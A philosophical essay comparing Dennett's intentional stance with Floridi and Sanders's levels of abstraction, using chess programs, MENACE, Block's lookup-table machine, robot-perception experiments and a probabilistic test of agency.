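The best-known objection to the theory, from Stephen Stich's *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted 2011), is that people often reason badly but still have beliefs. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives Stich two cents too little in change, his first thought is that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him. Similarly, an astronaut may send his craft into a spin because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. We explain mistakes like these every day by saying what people believed and what they overlooked. These explanations would make no sense if only an ideally rational system could have beliefs.

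Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. One, which he calls the hard line, is that talk of beliefs breaks down when someone's reasoning fails, and we have to predict from the design or physical stance. Dennett supports this with an analogy to a large population of poor chess players whose average game contains three illegal moves that neither player notices. We would say that they play ordinary chess badly, not that they play a different game with an "Official Tolerance Rule" that permits three illegal moves. Similarly, Dennett argues that the standard for belief is full rationality, and that a theory that permitted a certain amount of error would confuse the standard with what people get away with.

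Stich replies that it matters what kind of error someone makes. Imagine a factory worker, Otto, who must order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He sees the light and remembers the instruction, but says it just never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We find this so strange that we look for a hidden motive, or doubt that he had really learned the instruction. Now imagine Oscar, a safety engineer at the same factory, who did not halt an operation that led to an explosion. His data logically implied that the operation was dangerous, but the theorem needed to show this was still unknown. We have no difficulty saying what Oscar believed. Yet a perfectly rational system would have drawn both conclusions, so the ideal of perfect rationality gives no reason to treat the two men differently.

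Stich also doubts that evolution supports the ideal. An animal that falls ill after eating one food and then avoids everything similar may have many false beliefs about what is poisonous, and live longer because of them. Natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true or well reasoned.

The other reply, which Stich calls the soft line, is to describe people as imperfect intentional systems with particular limits on memory and reasoning. Dennett never fully commits to it, but he comes close in a passage Stich quotes from *Three Kinds of Intentional Psychology*. He grants that we correct our predictions with generalisations learned from experience, but insists that this knowledge is "laid over a fundamental generative and normative framework". On this view, we still start from what it would be rational for people to think and do, then adjust for the mistakes we have learned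 from experience to expect.

Stich prefers the soft line but would drop the ideal altogether. He thinks we measure other people against ourselves, so that when we ascribe a belief to someone, we are saying that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it ourselves. This explains why the boy's mistake is easy to describe and Otto's is not, since most of us have made mistakes in arithmetic.

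Stich's view seems to describe how we talk about one another better than the hard line does, but it is less useful for systems that are very unlike us. Dennett asks how we could predict the inhabitants of a distant planet who resemble us in no obvious way. If natural selection has shaped them, we can identify what helps and threatens them and work out what a rational creature with their needs would do. Comparing them with ourselves would help little. The soft line can cover both people and such aliens, because it starts from rationality and adds what we learn about particular failings. For the simplest chess program, we could say that it wants to win pieces but looks only one move ahead, and we would correctly predict its blunder. But "looks only one move ahead" describes the program's design, so the intentional and design stances are hard to separate here.

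### Higher-order intentional systems

So far, the beliefs and desires we have ascribed to the computer have been about the board. People also have beliefs and desires about other people's beliefs and desires. Dennett calls a system to which we ascribe these a higher-order intentional system. If you moved your knight to d5 as bait, you wanted the computer to believe that it could take the knight safely. This is a desire about a belief, so when we ascribe it to you, we treat you as a second-order intentional system. A computer that declines the bait because it has found the checkmate needs only first-order beliefs and desires. If it declined because it believed that you wanted it to believe that the knight was free, it would be a third-order system.

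We constantly ascribe mental states, usually without noticing. Dennett asks why it would be a bad idea to let each Oxford college grant degrees whenever it saw fit. The full answer is long, but most people could easily work it out by thinking about the reasons people would have for giving others reasons to act. For example, an employer would wonder why a college had awarded a degree, and a college that knew this would try to influence what employers thought.

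We should judge higher-order descriptions, like any others, by what they predict. Suppose the computer sets you a trap that you have fallen into before. We could say that it expects you not to notice the checkmate, which is a belief about what you will believe. But if the program only stores the result of each earlier game, it is enough to say that it believes this move usually wins. The two descriptions lead to different predictions only in positions that neither of you has played before. There, a computer with a model of what you tend to overlook could set a new trap of the same kind, while one with only a list of results would have no basis for doing so.

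## Whether the intentional stance is one level of abstraction

Switching between Dennett's three stances towards a chess computer looks a lot like describing one machine at three levels of abstraction. If it is, the intentional stance is one of the levels an observer might choose, and Dennett's account of belief is a special case of Floridi and Sanders's method.

### Marr, Pylyshyn and Dennett

Floridi comes close to this view in his 2008 paper, where he compares Dennett's stances with two other schemes from the study of the mind. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr held that we can understand an information-processing system only by describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why this suits its task. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its input and output, and the steps from one to the other. The implementational level covers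 the physical details. For a pocket calculator, these might be addition, adding digits column by column, and the circuits. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn similarly distinguished semantic, syntactic and physical levels.

Floridi says we could readily write each of these schemes as a gradient of three levels, though he does not do so himself. He also describes Dennett's physical stance as how one might build a system that follows the right design principles, which makes the stances sound more like Marr's levels than they are. Marr expected his levels to link up, at least in principle, "into a cohesive whole". Dennett's stances can conflict, as they do for the simple chess program that looks no further than its own move. This difference matters because the levels of a gradient have to be consistent.

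### Organisation, explanation and abstraction

Floridi has a reservation about all three schemes, which is that they run together things he wants to keep apart.

Levels of organisation are supposed to belong to the system itself, as a layered structure that a good description uncovers. Levels of explanation depend on what we want to know or do. A teacher and a student approach the same exam question differently, and a beginner's manual explains how to use a machine but not why it works. Floridi counts levels of explanation as an important kind of level of abstraction. A user wants to work with a software package, while a programmer wants to know how the machine runs it, which gives two levels of explanation. The user therefore deals with the graphic interface and the programmer with the code, which are two levels of abstraction. The software's architecture is a matter of organisation.

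Floridi thinks that Marr, Pylyshyn and Dennett privilege explanation and so conceal their ontological commitments, meaning the kinds of things they accept as existing. He suspects them of choosing a level of analysis because it matches how they take the system to be organised, without justifying that view. He considers this serious because he agrees with recent critics that the idea that reality itself has levels is probably untenable.

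The commitments are easier to see in Floridi's method. When we choose observables, we accept that there are things of certain types, and when we endorse a model, we accept particular instances of them. In *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*, he compares this to deciding on a kind of car and then buying one. If we list belief among the observables of a chess program, we accept that the program is the kind of thing that can have beliefs before we ascribe any to it.

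He makes the charge against all three writers in a single paragraph, and it does not obviously fit Dennett's 1971 paper, where Dennett openly treats intentional systems as relative to an observer's strategy. The charge better fits the bolder claim of *True Believers*. There Dennett moves from a successful explanation to a claim about what the system is, though he does so openly and with an argument.

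### An intentional level for a chess program

The intentional stance is at most a recipe for writing a level of abstraction for each system. Dennett's stances seem closest to levels of explanation, which would make them levels of abstraction too, but a level needs observables with definite types, and a stance doesn't specify any. For the mouse in the maze, we would need observables about the cat and the cheese, and for the chess computer, observables about moves and pieces. We can then test whether a level written this way fits into a gradient. Neither Floridi nor Dennett wrote out such a level, so the version below is only one attempt.

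Take the earlier chess position, in which capturing your knight lets you give checkmate. The intentional level has three observables:

- Belief, b: the result that the program expects from each legal move. The possible results are that it wins the knight, threatens the knight, changes nothing, loses the rook or loses to checkmate.
- Desire, d: a ranking of these five results from best to worst, with ties allowed.
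- Move, m: one of the sixteen legal moves.

The behaviour at this level is rationality, which we can state as a predicate:

p_A(b, d, m): there is no legal move x for which d ranks b(x) above b(m)

The more concrete level has two observables, the internal state c of the machine and the move m. Its behaviour, p_C(c, m), is true for the combinations that the machine can show. To join the levels, we need a relation between them. It must match each move with itself and specify which beliefs and desires go with which internal states. Rationality, translated into concrete terms, is then:

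P(p_A)(c, m): at least one belief b and desire d that go with c make p_A(b, d, m) true

Floridi's consistency condition, that p_C implies P(p_A), here means that every move the machine can make must be rational given some belief and desire that go with its state at the time. Whether the condition holds depends on which beliefs and desires go with each state.

### If we may choose the beliefs freely

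Suppose any belief and any desire may go with any state. When the simple program takes the knight, we can say it expects to win a piece and does not expect the checkmate, which makes the capture rational. If it moved its rook to e8, where your rook would capture it and give checkmate, we could say it wanted to lose. If it picked its moves at random, we could say it ranked all five results equally. For any move, some belief and desire will justify it, so P(p_A) is true for every combination and the condition rules nothing out.

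A larger set of observables would not help. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They represent a system by its policy, which specifies how it would respond, perhaps with some randomness, to any sequence of inputs. To ascribe beliefs and a goal to the system, we imagine an environment and an event in it that counts as success. The ascription is permissible if no other policy would make success in that environment more likely.

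McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one permissible ascription, though it may be trivial. For example, if we ascribe a goal that nothing the system does can affect, all policies do equally well. They also show that for any deterministic policy there is an ascription that makes it the only optimal one. In this ascription, the system believes that any departure from what it does would make success impossible. This works for a lectern as well as for a chess computer. They call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

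The theorem is less damaging to Dennett than it may seem. McGregor and colleagues suspect such an ascription would rarely, if ever, help explain a real system. They say their framework lacks a crucial part of Dennett's idea, that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They can use it to determine which ascriptions are permissible, but not which are better. Dennett also never let us choose beliefs freely, since he thinks we should ascribe the ones the system ought to have.

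### If the program has the beliefs it ought to have

By Dennett's rule for beliefs, the chess program ought to know what each move leads to, since it has access to the whole board. It ought to want to win the knight and avoid checkmate. Its state now corresponds to only one belief and one desire, and P(p_A) is true only for the seven moves that threaten the knight.

The condition now has some content, but the simple program violates it. This program takes the knight, so p_C permits a combination that P(p_A) excludes.

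The same difficulty arises with a well-designed program. Such a program may find the checkmate, decide to advance a pawn to h6, and store this move in memory, where a faulty chip changes it to the capture. The machine can do this, so p_C permits it, but P(p_A) still excludes it. The design and physical stances conflict in the same way. A clock with a broken spring is physically possible, but a description on which the alarm rings at the set time excludes it. Dennett's three stances therefore fail to form a consistent gradient even before we bring in beliefs.

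Floridi's four traffic lights would have the same problem without his qualification "assuming they work properly". We could make the same assumption about the chess computer and leave out the states in which its hardware is broken. This would exclude the faulty chip but not the simple program, which works exactly as its programmer intended. To exclude the program as well, we would have to limit p_C to machines that play rationally, and then the condition would hold only because we had built it in.

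Floridi calls the consistency conditions on gradients "in general quite weak" and later calls the condition "a remarkably strong one". The chess example suggests how both descriptions could be right, depending on the relation between the levels. The condition excludes nothing if that relation is loose, but even an ordinary mistake violates it if the relation is tight.

### Two ascriptions for one machine

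A compromise might be to allow any beliefs and desires that correctly predict the program's moves, whether or not it ought to have them. We could then say that the simple program wants to avoid checkmate but overlooks your replies, or that it foresees your replies but cares only about being ahead in pieces immediately after its own move. (The second description would need a longer list of results, one that separates the piece count after its move from what happens next.) Both descriptions imply that it will take the knight, and they predict the same moves in every possible chess position, because not seeing the replies and not caring about them have the same effect on the board.

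The same internal state here goes with two different combinations of belief and desire. This breaks the stricter condition for a nested gradient, which allows each concrete state at most one abstract counterpart. The levels might still satisfy the general consistency condition, but there is no longer a function from the machine's state to its beliefs.

Dennett's rule would give us such a function, because it selects a single belief and desire, but the machine's blunders violate that rule. Loosening it enough to allow the blunders usually lets several ascriptions fit, and any version strict enough to leave only one conflicts with the blunders.

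Some machines meet strict conditions on both their internal states and their outputs. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a machine whose internal workings we know and assign each of its states a belief, in the form of probabilities about an imagined world. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which one must act well without seeing the full state of the world.) When an input arrives, the machine must move to a state whose assigned belief matches the result of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. Its output must also be the best action for that belief. In their worked example, the machine's state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that the hidden state of the world is 1. The machine takes one action if the number is below 0.1188 and another if it is higher.

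Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs to be consistent over time, which keeps the condition from being empty, but the beliefs need not be correct. A machine could make some kinds of blunder because its picture of the world is mistaken and still pass. The interpreter has to supply the imagined world, the goal and the assignment of beliefs, and a different interpreter may supply others, so they propose to call the machine together with its interpretation an agent. They also require exact updating by Bayes' theorem, which excludes machines that only approximate it.

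### What each side could answer

Someone who wants to treat the intentional stance as a level could describe a blunder as emergent. Floridi defines a behaviour as emergent, relative to a nested gradient of two levels, if it is possible at the concrete level but its translation does not satisfy the abstract behaviour. He says this typically happens because the concrete level includes a mechanism that the abstract level leaves out for simplicity. This fits the program's capture of the knight, since the intentional level leaves out how far the program looks ahead. But the definition conflicts with his definition of a gradient. If the levels are nested and consistent, every possible concrete behaviour translates into a possible abstract one, so no behaviour can be emergent unless he relaxes one of the two definitions.

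Changing the level would be more in the spirit of the method. Floridi holds that when the behaviour at a level does not match what we find, we have either defined the behaviour wrongly or chosen the wrong observables. We could therefore add an observable for how many moves ahead the program looks, and define a rational move as the best one it can find within this limit. The simple program's capture would then be consistent with the intentional level. The condition would still exclude the capture for a working program that looks at your replies. McGregor and colleagues make a similar adjustment when they ask whether a policy is the best within a restricted class, such as policies that use little memory. They suspect that such limits may help separate good ascriptions from bad ones.

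Floridi can accept this answer, because two levels may share observables. It is harder for Dennett to accept, because how far a program looks ahead is a fact about its design, so the two stances would no longer be separate. The answer also does not deal with the faulty chip unless we add observables for every way the hardware might fail.

Dennett could reply that he meant rationality as a standard, not as a description of everything a system can do, and that a machine may fall short of the standard without showing that it is wrong. When a prediction fails, he first looks for something the system did not know, whereas Floridi would have us revise the level of abstraction. I think this is the deepest difference between them on this question, because Floridi's "behaviour" is a predicate that is either true or false of what the system can show.

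John McCarthy's *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) offers some support for this reply. McCarthy argued that a concept such as belief has meaning only within approximate theories, and that we can unjustly destroy it by demanding a test that works in every possible state of the world. The consistency condition seems to be such a demand, since it covers every state the machine can be in, including the one with the faulty chip. Floridi also wants simple descriptions to approximate complex systems, but he requires an exact predicate at each level and has no version of the condition that only has to hold most of the time.

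We could also accommodate Dennett by adding annotations to levels. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *On Floridi's Method of Levels of Abstraction*, argues that levels need these annotations, which are separate from the observables and state what perspective we should take towards them. The annotations are meant to express what a level means and to reconcile the method with other approaches. He applies the extended method to abstract machines, but it suits the chess program well. We could write two levels with the same observables for belief, desire and move, and annotate one as a description of what the program does and the other as a standard for judging it. The blunder would then refute the description but not the standard.

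With such an annotation, we can reasonably call the intentional stance a way of producing levels of abstraction. But the consistency condition applies only to observables and their behaviours, so we cannot use it to check the annotation. Much of what distinguishes Dennett's account, including the idea that a system ought to have certain beliefs, would then lie outside the formal part of Floridi's method.

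### Which stance the three criteria belong to

The criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability don't refer to a system's physical make-up or to its beliefs and goals, so they belong to neither Dennett's physical stance nor his intentional stance. A set of matchboxes and a computer program, for example, can both meet them.

The design stance is closer, because a transition rule is rather like a design. But when we take the design stance, we assume that the system will do what it was designed to do. The criteria don't require this assumption, so even the wrongly operated copy of MENACE meets them. The criteria therefore don't belong to any of the stances. We can apply them to any description in terms of states and transitions, including one written from the intentional stance.

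Suppose our chess program learns from its games, and we describe it by its beliefs, desires and moves. It is interactive, because your move changes its beliefs. It is also autonomous if it keeps calculating while you think, because its beliefs then change without a stimulus. To be adaptable, it would have to change the rule that takes it from one state to the next. At this level the rule is to revise its beliefs and choose its moves rationally, and the program follows it in every game. Everything it learns is a new belief, just as everything MENACE learns is a change of beads at the system level. Awkwardly, then, the program is not an agent on Floridi and Sanders's criteria at the level where we ascribe beliefs to it, because it is not adaptable there, and the same is true of a perfectly rational person.

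Floridi and Sanders would probably reject this, because they want human beings to count as agents. They could appeal to their remark about systems that visibly store their own transition rules, since a belief such as "taking a knight on d5 usually loses" works much like a stored rule. But that remark also made it hard to say whether MENACE adapts at the system level.

A better solution is to give up the assumption of perfect rationality. If the program learns through play to look two moves ahead instead of one, it has changed how it gets from what it sees to what it does, not just what it believes. The same is true of a person who learns to think before acting. On this reading, a system can be adaptable at the intentional level only if its rationality has limits and those limits can change.

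## What counts as evidence of agency

Floridi and Sanders judge agency by the chosen observables, while Dennett judges it by whether the intentional stance yields successful predictions that the physical and design stances could not practically match. Both methods count people as agents and exclude lecterns, but they classify some ordinary machines differently. They also differ on whether looking inside a machine should change our minds.

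### Observed changes and successful predictions

Floridi and Sanders let an observer use only the evidence available at her level of abstraction. If she has only 30 seconds of film, she cannot count a rock's slow erosion as interaction, even though she knows that rocks erode.

They treat minds in the same way, and dismiss claims about mental states outside the chosen observables as "psychological speculation". An observer may include a belief among her observables, as we did for the chess program, but she must then give it definite values and say how those values relate to the machine.

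For Dennett, we can have good evidence for a belief without observing it. We predict where a mouse will go from the belief we ascribe to it about some cheese, and then we watch. Each correct prediction supports the ascription a little, as it would any hypothesis. *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (Datteri, 2025) quotes a passage in which Dennett limits what this evidence supports. Dennett's 1971 definition does not say that an intentional system really has beliefs and desires.

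It is not always clear what counts as a successful prediction, because the prediction depends on what we take to be rational. Datteri (2026) points out in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that Dennett raised the question of what rationality is and answered, "I don't say." Datteri's example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on. We ascribe to it the desire to recharge and the belief that its docking station is in the kitchen, so we expect it to turn towards the kitchen. If it turns the other way, we could give up the ascription, or we could suppose that it believes there is a more powerful docking station in the dining room. Two observers with different ideas of rationality might also predict different actions from the same beliefs and desires. Floridi and Sanders's criteria are more definite, since two people with the same observables and recordings should at least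 agree on whether the system changed state without input.

### A thermostat and a coat of paint

An ordinary thermostat turns on the heating when the room falls below a set temperature and turns it off again when the room is warm. If we observe the temperature and the heater, the thermostat meets only one of Floridi and Sanders's three criteria for agency. It is interactive, but it is not autonomous, because it changes state only when the temperature changes, and it is not adaptable, because nothing that happens to it alters its rule. If it had an indicator that changed colour with the temperature, and we recorded only the colour, it would look autonomous because we would see it change for no visible reason. It still would not be adaptable, so it would not be an agent.

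Dennett counts the thermostat as an intentional system, but only just. In *True Believers* he suggests ascribing about half a dozen beliefs to it, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. He admits that this is too generous, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to other devices. We can say only that it believes some unspecified thing is too far one way or the other.

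Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. We might give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that they can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to work out that it is probably somewhere cold if it is in Winnipeg in December. Each addition leaves fewer things that its states could plausibly be about, and gives us more reason to say that it has beliefs about the temperature of the room. Dennett thinks there is no particular moment when it becomes a believer.

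None of these improvements would make the thermostat an agent for Floridi and Sanders. An eye and an ear would give it more ways to interact, but it would still change only in response to input, and its rule would stay the same. The self-adjusting thermostat they count as an agent might be harder to predict from the intentional stance than the ordinary one, since we would no longer know what temperature it was aiming at.

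A successful prediction about a thermostat is also weak evidence for beliefs and desires in particular. Datteri describes the psychologist John Anderson's method of rational analysis, in which we specify a system's goal, model its environment, make some assumptions about its limits, and work out the best behaviour. In this sense, we can say that the thermostat's goal is to keep the room within a certain temperature range without saying that it desires anything. This description gives the same predictions as Dennett's, so the thermostat's behaviour gives us no reason to prefer either.

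Floridi and Sanders are more generous about SmartPaint, since they count it as an agent at one level. We could take the intentional stance and say that the paint believes the bridge is in danger and wants the engineers to know, but this adds nothing to what we know from the design, which is that the paint's electrical properties change when the structure vibrates. It could also mislead us, because we would expect anything that really wanted to warn the engineers to try something else if they ignored the signal, and the paint would not.

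The thermostat has the same weakness to some extent. If the heater breaks, the thermostat keeps signalling to it and never tries to get someone to close the window. But the desire we ascribe to the thermostat is at least about something it controls, and it stops acting when the room is warm enough. The two devices therefore differ in degree, as we would expect from Dennett's account.

Lucas (2012), in *Levels of Abstraction and Morality*, considers Floridi and Sanders's examples particularly problematic and denies that there are any natural levels of abstraction. The paint is an agent only at an intermediate level of detail. If no level is natural, we can defend that one only by its purpose, and it is hard to think of a purpose for which an engineer would need to call the paint an agent.

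### Looking inside MENACE

MENACE, the matchbox machine, is an agent for someone who watches a tournament but not for someone who also sees the beads and the manual. We can instead treat it as a player that tries not to lose. In one game, MENACE has O's in the centre and the bottom right corner, and its opponent has X's in the two top corners. The opponent will win with the top middle square unless MENACE takes it now, so we predict that MENACE will play there.

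If MENACE has played this position often enough against a competent opponent, the prediction is correct, because every other choice loses and the operator has gradually removed the beads for those squares. If we then open the matchbox, we find that all the remaining beads are the colour for the top middle square. This explains how MENACE comes to make the right move, but it doesn't improve our prediction.

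One could reply that we no longer need the intentional stance, because we can read the move directly from the beads. If Dennett requires that we need the stance, then opening the boxes would also stop MENACE from being an intentional system, and the two accounts would agree. Dennett's view that the strategy's success is an objective fact seems to avoid this result. Someone who had never seen the beads would still predict MENACE's moves just as accurately after we had read them. The intentional description is also much shorter, since it lets us predict a move in every position from the rules of the game and a single desire, while an observer who relies on the beads has to check about 300 boxes.

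The accounts also disagree about when MENACE is an agent. At the start, if the box holds equal numbers of beads for the five squares, MENACE blocks the top row only one time in five, so the prediction that it will block is usually wrong. We could say that it wants not to lose but doesn't yet know how, though this would not tell us where it will play. Yet during this period a tournament observer can see its play changing, which is evidence of adaptability. Suppose the operator stops adjusting the beads once MENACE has learned to play well. An observer who starts watching then will find that its rule never changes, so for Floridi and Sanders it is not an agent. For Dennett, however, this is when treating it as a player predicts its moves best.

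The wrongly operated copy, which gains beads when it loses, would change in the opposite direction. After enough games, we would predict it best by supposing that it wants to lose. Floridi and Sanders would still classify it the same way as the original.

### Block's table machine

If our predictions about MENACE are as good after we open it as they were before, we might wonder whether anything we found inside a machine should make us withdraw an ascription. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine for which he thought the answer was obviously yes.

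Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that holds a conversation using a look-up table, which stores answers instead of working them out. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay about philosophical zombies, gives the example of a program that multiplies any two whole numbers from 1 to 100. It can calculate each product when asked, or it can store all 10,000 products and look up the right one. Block's machine takes Turing's test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with it for a fixed time, such as an hour.

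Before the test, the programmers list every opening message that the interrogator could type and write one sensible reply to each. They then list everything the interrogator could type in answer to each reply, write a reply to each of those, and continue until they have covered the whole hour. The resulting tree is enormous but finite, because nobody can type an unlimited amount in an hour. During the test, the machine finds the interrogator's message on the current branch and prints the reply stored there. John McCarthy had mentioned a program like this in passing in 1956, but Block was the first to analyse it thoroughly.

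The machine's replies would all be sensible, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He used it to defend psychologism, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the kind of information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even though only one is intelligent. Grant (2022) concludes in a set of lecture slides that passing Turing's test is not sufficient for being intelligent, because the machine, called "Blockhead" in the slides, passes without using any intelligence.

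The example is awkward for Dennett because we could predict the machine's answers from the intentional stance roughly as well as we predict a person's, which by the standard of *True Believers* would make it a believer in the fullest sense. Dennett replies that the machine is not a real possibility. To hold an unrestricted conversation, it would need a table larger than the visible universe and would have to search it at trillions of times the speed of light. In a passage that *GAZP vs. GLUT* quotes, he calls the machine "Ned Block's Giant Lookup Table fantasy".

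A rough calculation supports his claim about the size. If the interrogator could choose from only 1,000 messages at each turn, there would be a million possible conversations after two turns and 10⁸¹ after 27, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. An hour is easily long enough for 27 turns, and a real interrogator has far more than 1,000 things to say.

Block accepts that nobody could build the machine. He says his point is conceptual and concerns whether the capacity to respond sensibly for a fixed time is enough for intelligence. Dennett's reply does not settle that question, but it helps with the question of evidence. If no such table can exist, an hour of sensible conversation is very good evidence that the other party is not looking up its answers. The blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) calls Block's argument the best one against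 such tests and says its author answered it in a paper called "There can be no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines".

Dennett also concedes that if he discovered that someone was controlled by a giant look-up table, he would conclude that they were an elaborate phony and not a person. So it seems he would withdraw an ascription because of what he found inside, even though all his predictions had succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that any system the strategy predicts well is a believer.

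Someone who wants to rely only on behaviour could instead look for a fault in the machine's behaviour. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One peculiarity is that an interrogator who typed the same messages on Monday and Tuesday would get exactly the same replies, because every test starts at the top of the same tree. The machine would never remark on the repetition.

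By Floridi and Sanders' criteria, the table machine is interactive in a single conversation. It is also autonomous in the same generous sense as MENACE, because an observer cannot tell what determines its replies. But its replies stay the same over many conversations, while MENACE's play changes over many games, so MENACE is an agent and the table machine is not. This result depends on how much conversation the table covers. The programmers could extend it to cover a week of conversations, with replies on Tuesday that depend on what the interrogator said on Monday. The machine would then appear to adapt until the table ran out.

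Seeing the table would settle the matter, since we would find that the machine had been following a fixed rule. Floridi and Sanders would then agree with Block that the machine lacks something, but their reason also applies to MENACE and any other program whose rules we can see. So at this level they cannot express Block's thought that a table of stored answers is a worse sort of mechanism than a program that works its answers out.

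### What the designer can see

Whoever filled in Block's table would have chosen every word the machine prints, so it seems natural to hold them responsible for what it says. Responsibility is less clear when a program rewrites its own table. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) ask in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* whether an artificial agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour.

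Grodzinsky and colleagues compare the user's level of abstraction with that of the designer, who can see the table that controls the agent. If the table can't be modified, the designer can tell the agent from a human being, even if it looks human to the user. They conclude, against Floridi and Sanders, that such an agent is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does.

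They then consider an agent that can modify its table completely. They suppose that it meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency and is capable of "learning*" and "intentionality*" (the asterisks presumably mean that these need not be the same as human learning and intention). Even so, they argue that its designer retains strong moral responsibility. MENACE seems to fall between the two cases, because playing changes its beads but never its manual.

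Floridi and Sanders prefer the user's level because users cannot read the code, but that reason does not apply to the company that wrote the program. A designer who described the program only as its users see it would ignore evidence she has. The fully modifiable table is a harder case, because after enough changes the designer may know no better than the user what the program will do next. Her responsibility must then rest on something else, such as her decision to release a program that would change in ways she could not foresee.

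### Experiments on how people describe robots

Psychologists have tested whether people take the intentional stance towards robots. It would be easy to mistake their results for evidence about the robots.

Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, showed 106 Italian speakers 34 short stories about a humanoid robot called iCub. Each story had three photographs with two explanations underneath. In one, iCub is playing cards with a man and leans towards his cards when he looks away. The two explanations were that iCub was trying to cheat and that it lost its balance for a moment. Participants moved a slider towards the explanation they found more plausible, from 0 for completely mechanistic to 100 for completely mentalistic.

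The average score was 40.73, so participants leaned somewhat towards mechanistic explanations. Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that the average is significantly above zero, but this is a weak test because nobody can score below zero. The differences between stories are more informative, with average scores ranging from about 10 for the most mechanistic story to 78 for the most mentalistic. Of the 89 participants who had no familiarity with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 averaged above it. Their answers tended to cluster at the two ends of the scale, so an average near the middle does not mean most people were undecided.

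Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the same stories to 353 French speakers and kept the 12 that worked best as a test. These fell into two groups, with an average score of 50.78 when the robot was with people and 30.62 when it was alone. The difference held up with another 135 French speakers, whose averages were 49.19 and 28.35, though the earlier analysis had found no such effect of the presence of people.

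The same robot, iCub, appeared with the same facial expression in all the original stories. Marchesi and colleagues invented the stories and digitally edited the pictures in ten of them. The scores therefore depend on the situation in the pictures, the wording of the explanations and the person answering, not on anything iCub did by itself. A participant's score correlated modestly with other features of that participant. Those who thought badly of robots in general tended to give lower scores, and those who enjoy demanding thought tended to give higher ones, which is the opposite of what Spatola and colleagues predicted in their introduction.

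We also cannot read a score of 40 as meaning that people treat the robot as 40% of an agent, because we don't know how a human would score in the same stories. Marchesi and colleagues tried to find out, but participants found it very strange to see human actions explained mechanically, and the person in the pictures came across as robotic.

Datteri doubts that the test shows that people take the intentional stance, because taking it requires assuming that the robot will act rationally on its beliefs and desires. Someone who thinks iCub wanted to cheat may have no view on whether it would do so rationally. Some of the mechanistic explanations may also be less mechanistic than they look. In one of them, iCub "tracked" a girl's hand movement, which arguably ascribes to it an internal state about the movement. We also can't tell from the slider whether participants believe that iCub has a mind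 or are only talking as if it did. Dennett's 1971 definition likewise allows people to talk this way without believing it.

An experiment with infants comes closer to testing the assumption of rationality. According to Datteri, Gergely and colleagues (1995) showed 12-month-olds a ball that took a curved path around an obstacle. When they removed the obstacle, the infants were more surprised if the ball took the same curved path than if it went straight to its goal. A comparison group had seen the ball take the curved path with nothing in its way. The infants in the first group seem to have expected the ball to take the sensible route. Since the experimenters chose the ball's path, the result is evidence about the infants' expectations rather than about the ball.

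To get evidence about iCub by Dennett's standard, an experimenter would need a working robot and people to predict what it would do next. Some would predict from its supposed beliefs and desires and others from what they knew of its design, and the experimenter would count how often each group was right.

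## Measuring agency by prediction

Machine learning researchers have run this kind of contest using probabilities instead of human guessers. They describe a system once in terms of goals and once without them, calculate how probable its behaviour is under each description, and compare the results.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. Describing it as a device means giving a rule that determines the probability of each next output directly from the inputs and outputs so far. Describing it as an agent means giving a utility function, which assigns a value to whatever might happen, and assuming that the system usually picks the output that leads to the most value. For example, "turn when there is a wall in front" describes a device, and "get to the red balloon" describes an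 agent. Orseau and colleagues present the device as a version of Dennett's physical stance and leave out his design stance, although a rule about turning at walls seems closer to the design stance.

We rarely know in advance which rule or goal to try. Orseau and colleagues therefore average over many rules, and separately over many goals, after giving each a weight. Let M_d be the probability of the observed outputs averaged over the devices, and M_g their probability averaged over the agents. If we start with even odds, Bayes' theorem gives:

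P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

For example, if the behaviour has a probability of 0.03 under the agents and 0.01 under the devices, the probability that the system is an agent is 75%.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices react only to what is in the next cell and to their own last move, which makes 24 situations and about 10¹⁴ possible rules. The agents aim to reach one of the balloons and take the best step towards it, except when they make mistakes, which they do at some rate. Orseau and colleagues chose the paths themselves. The table gives the negative logarithm of each path's probability, so a lower number means a better description.

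| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon by a roundabout route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
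| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

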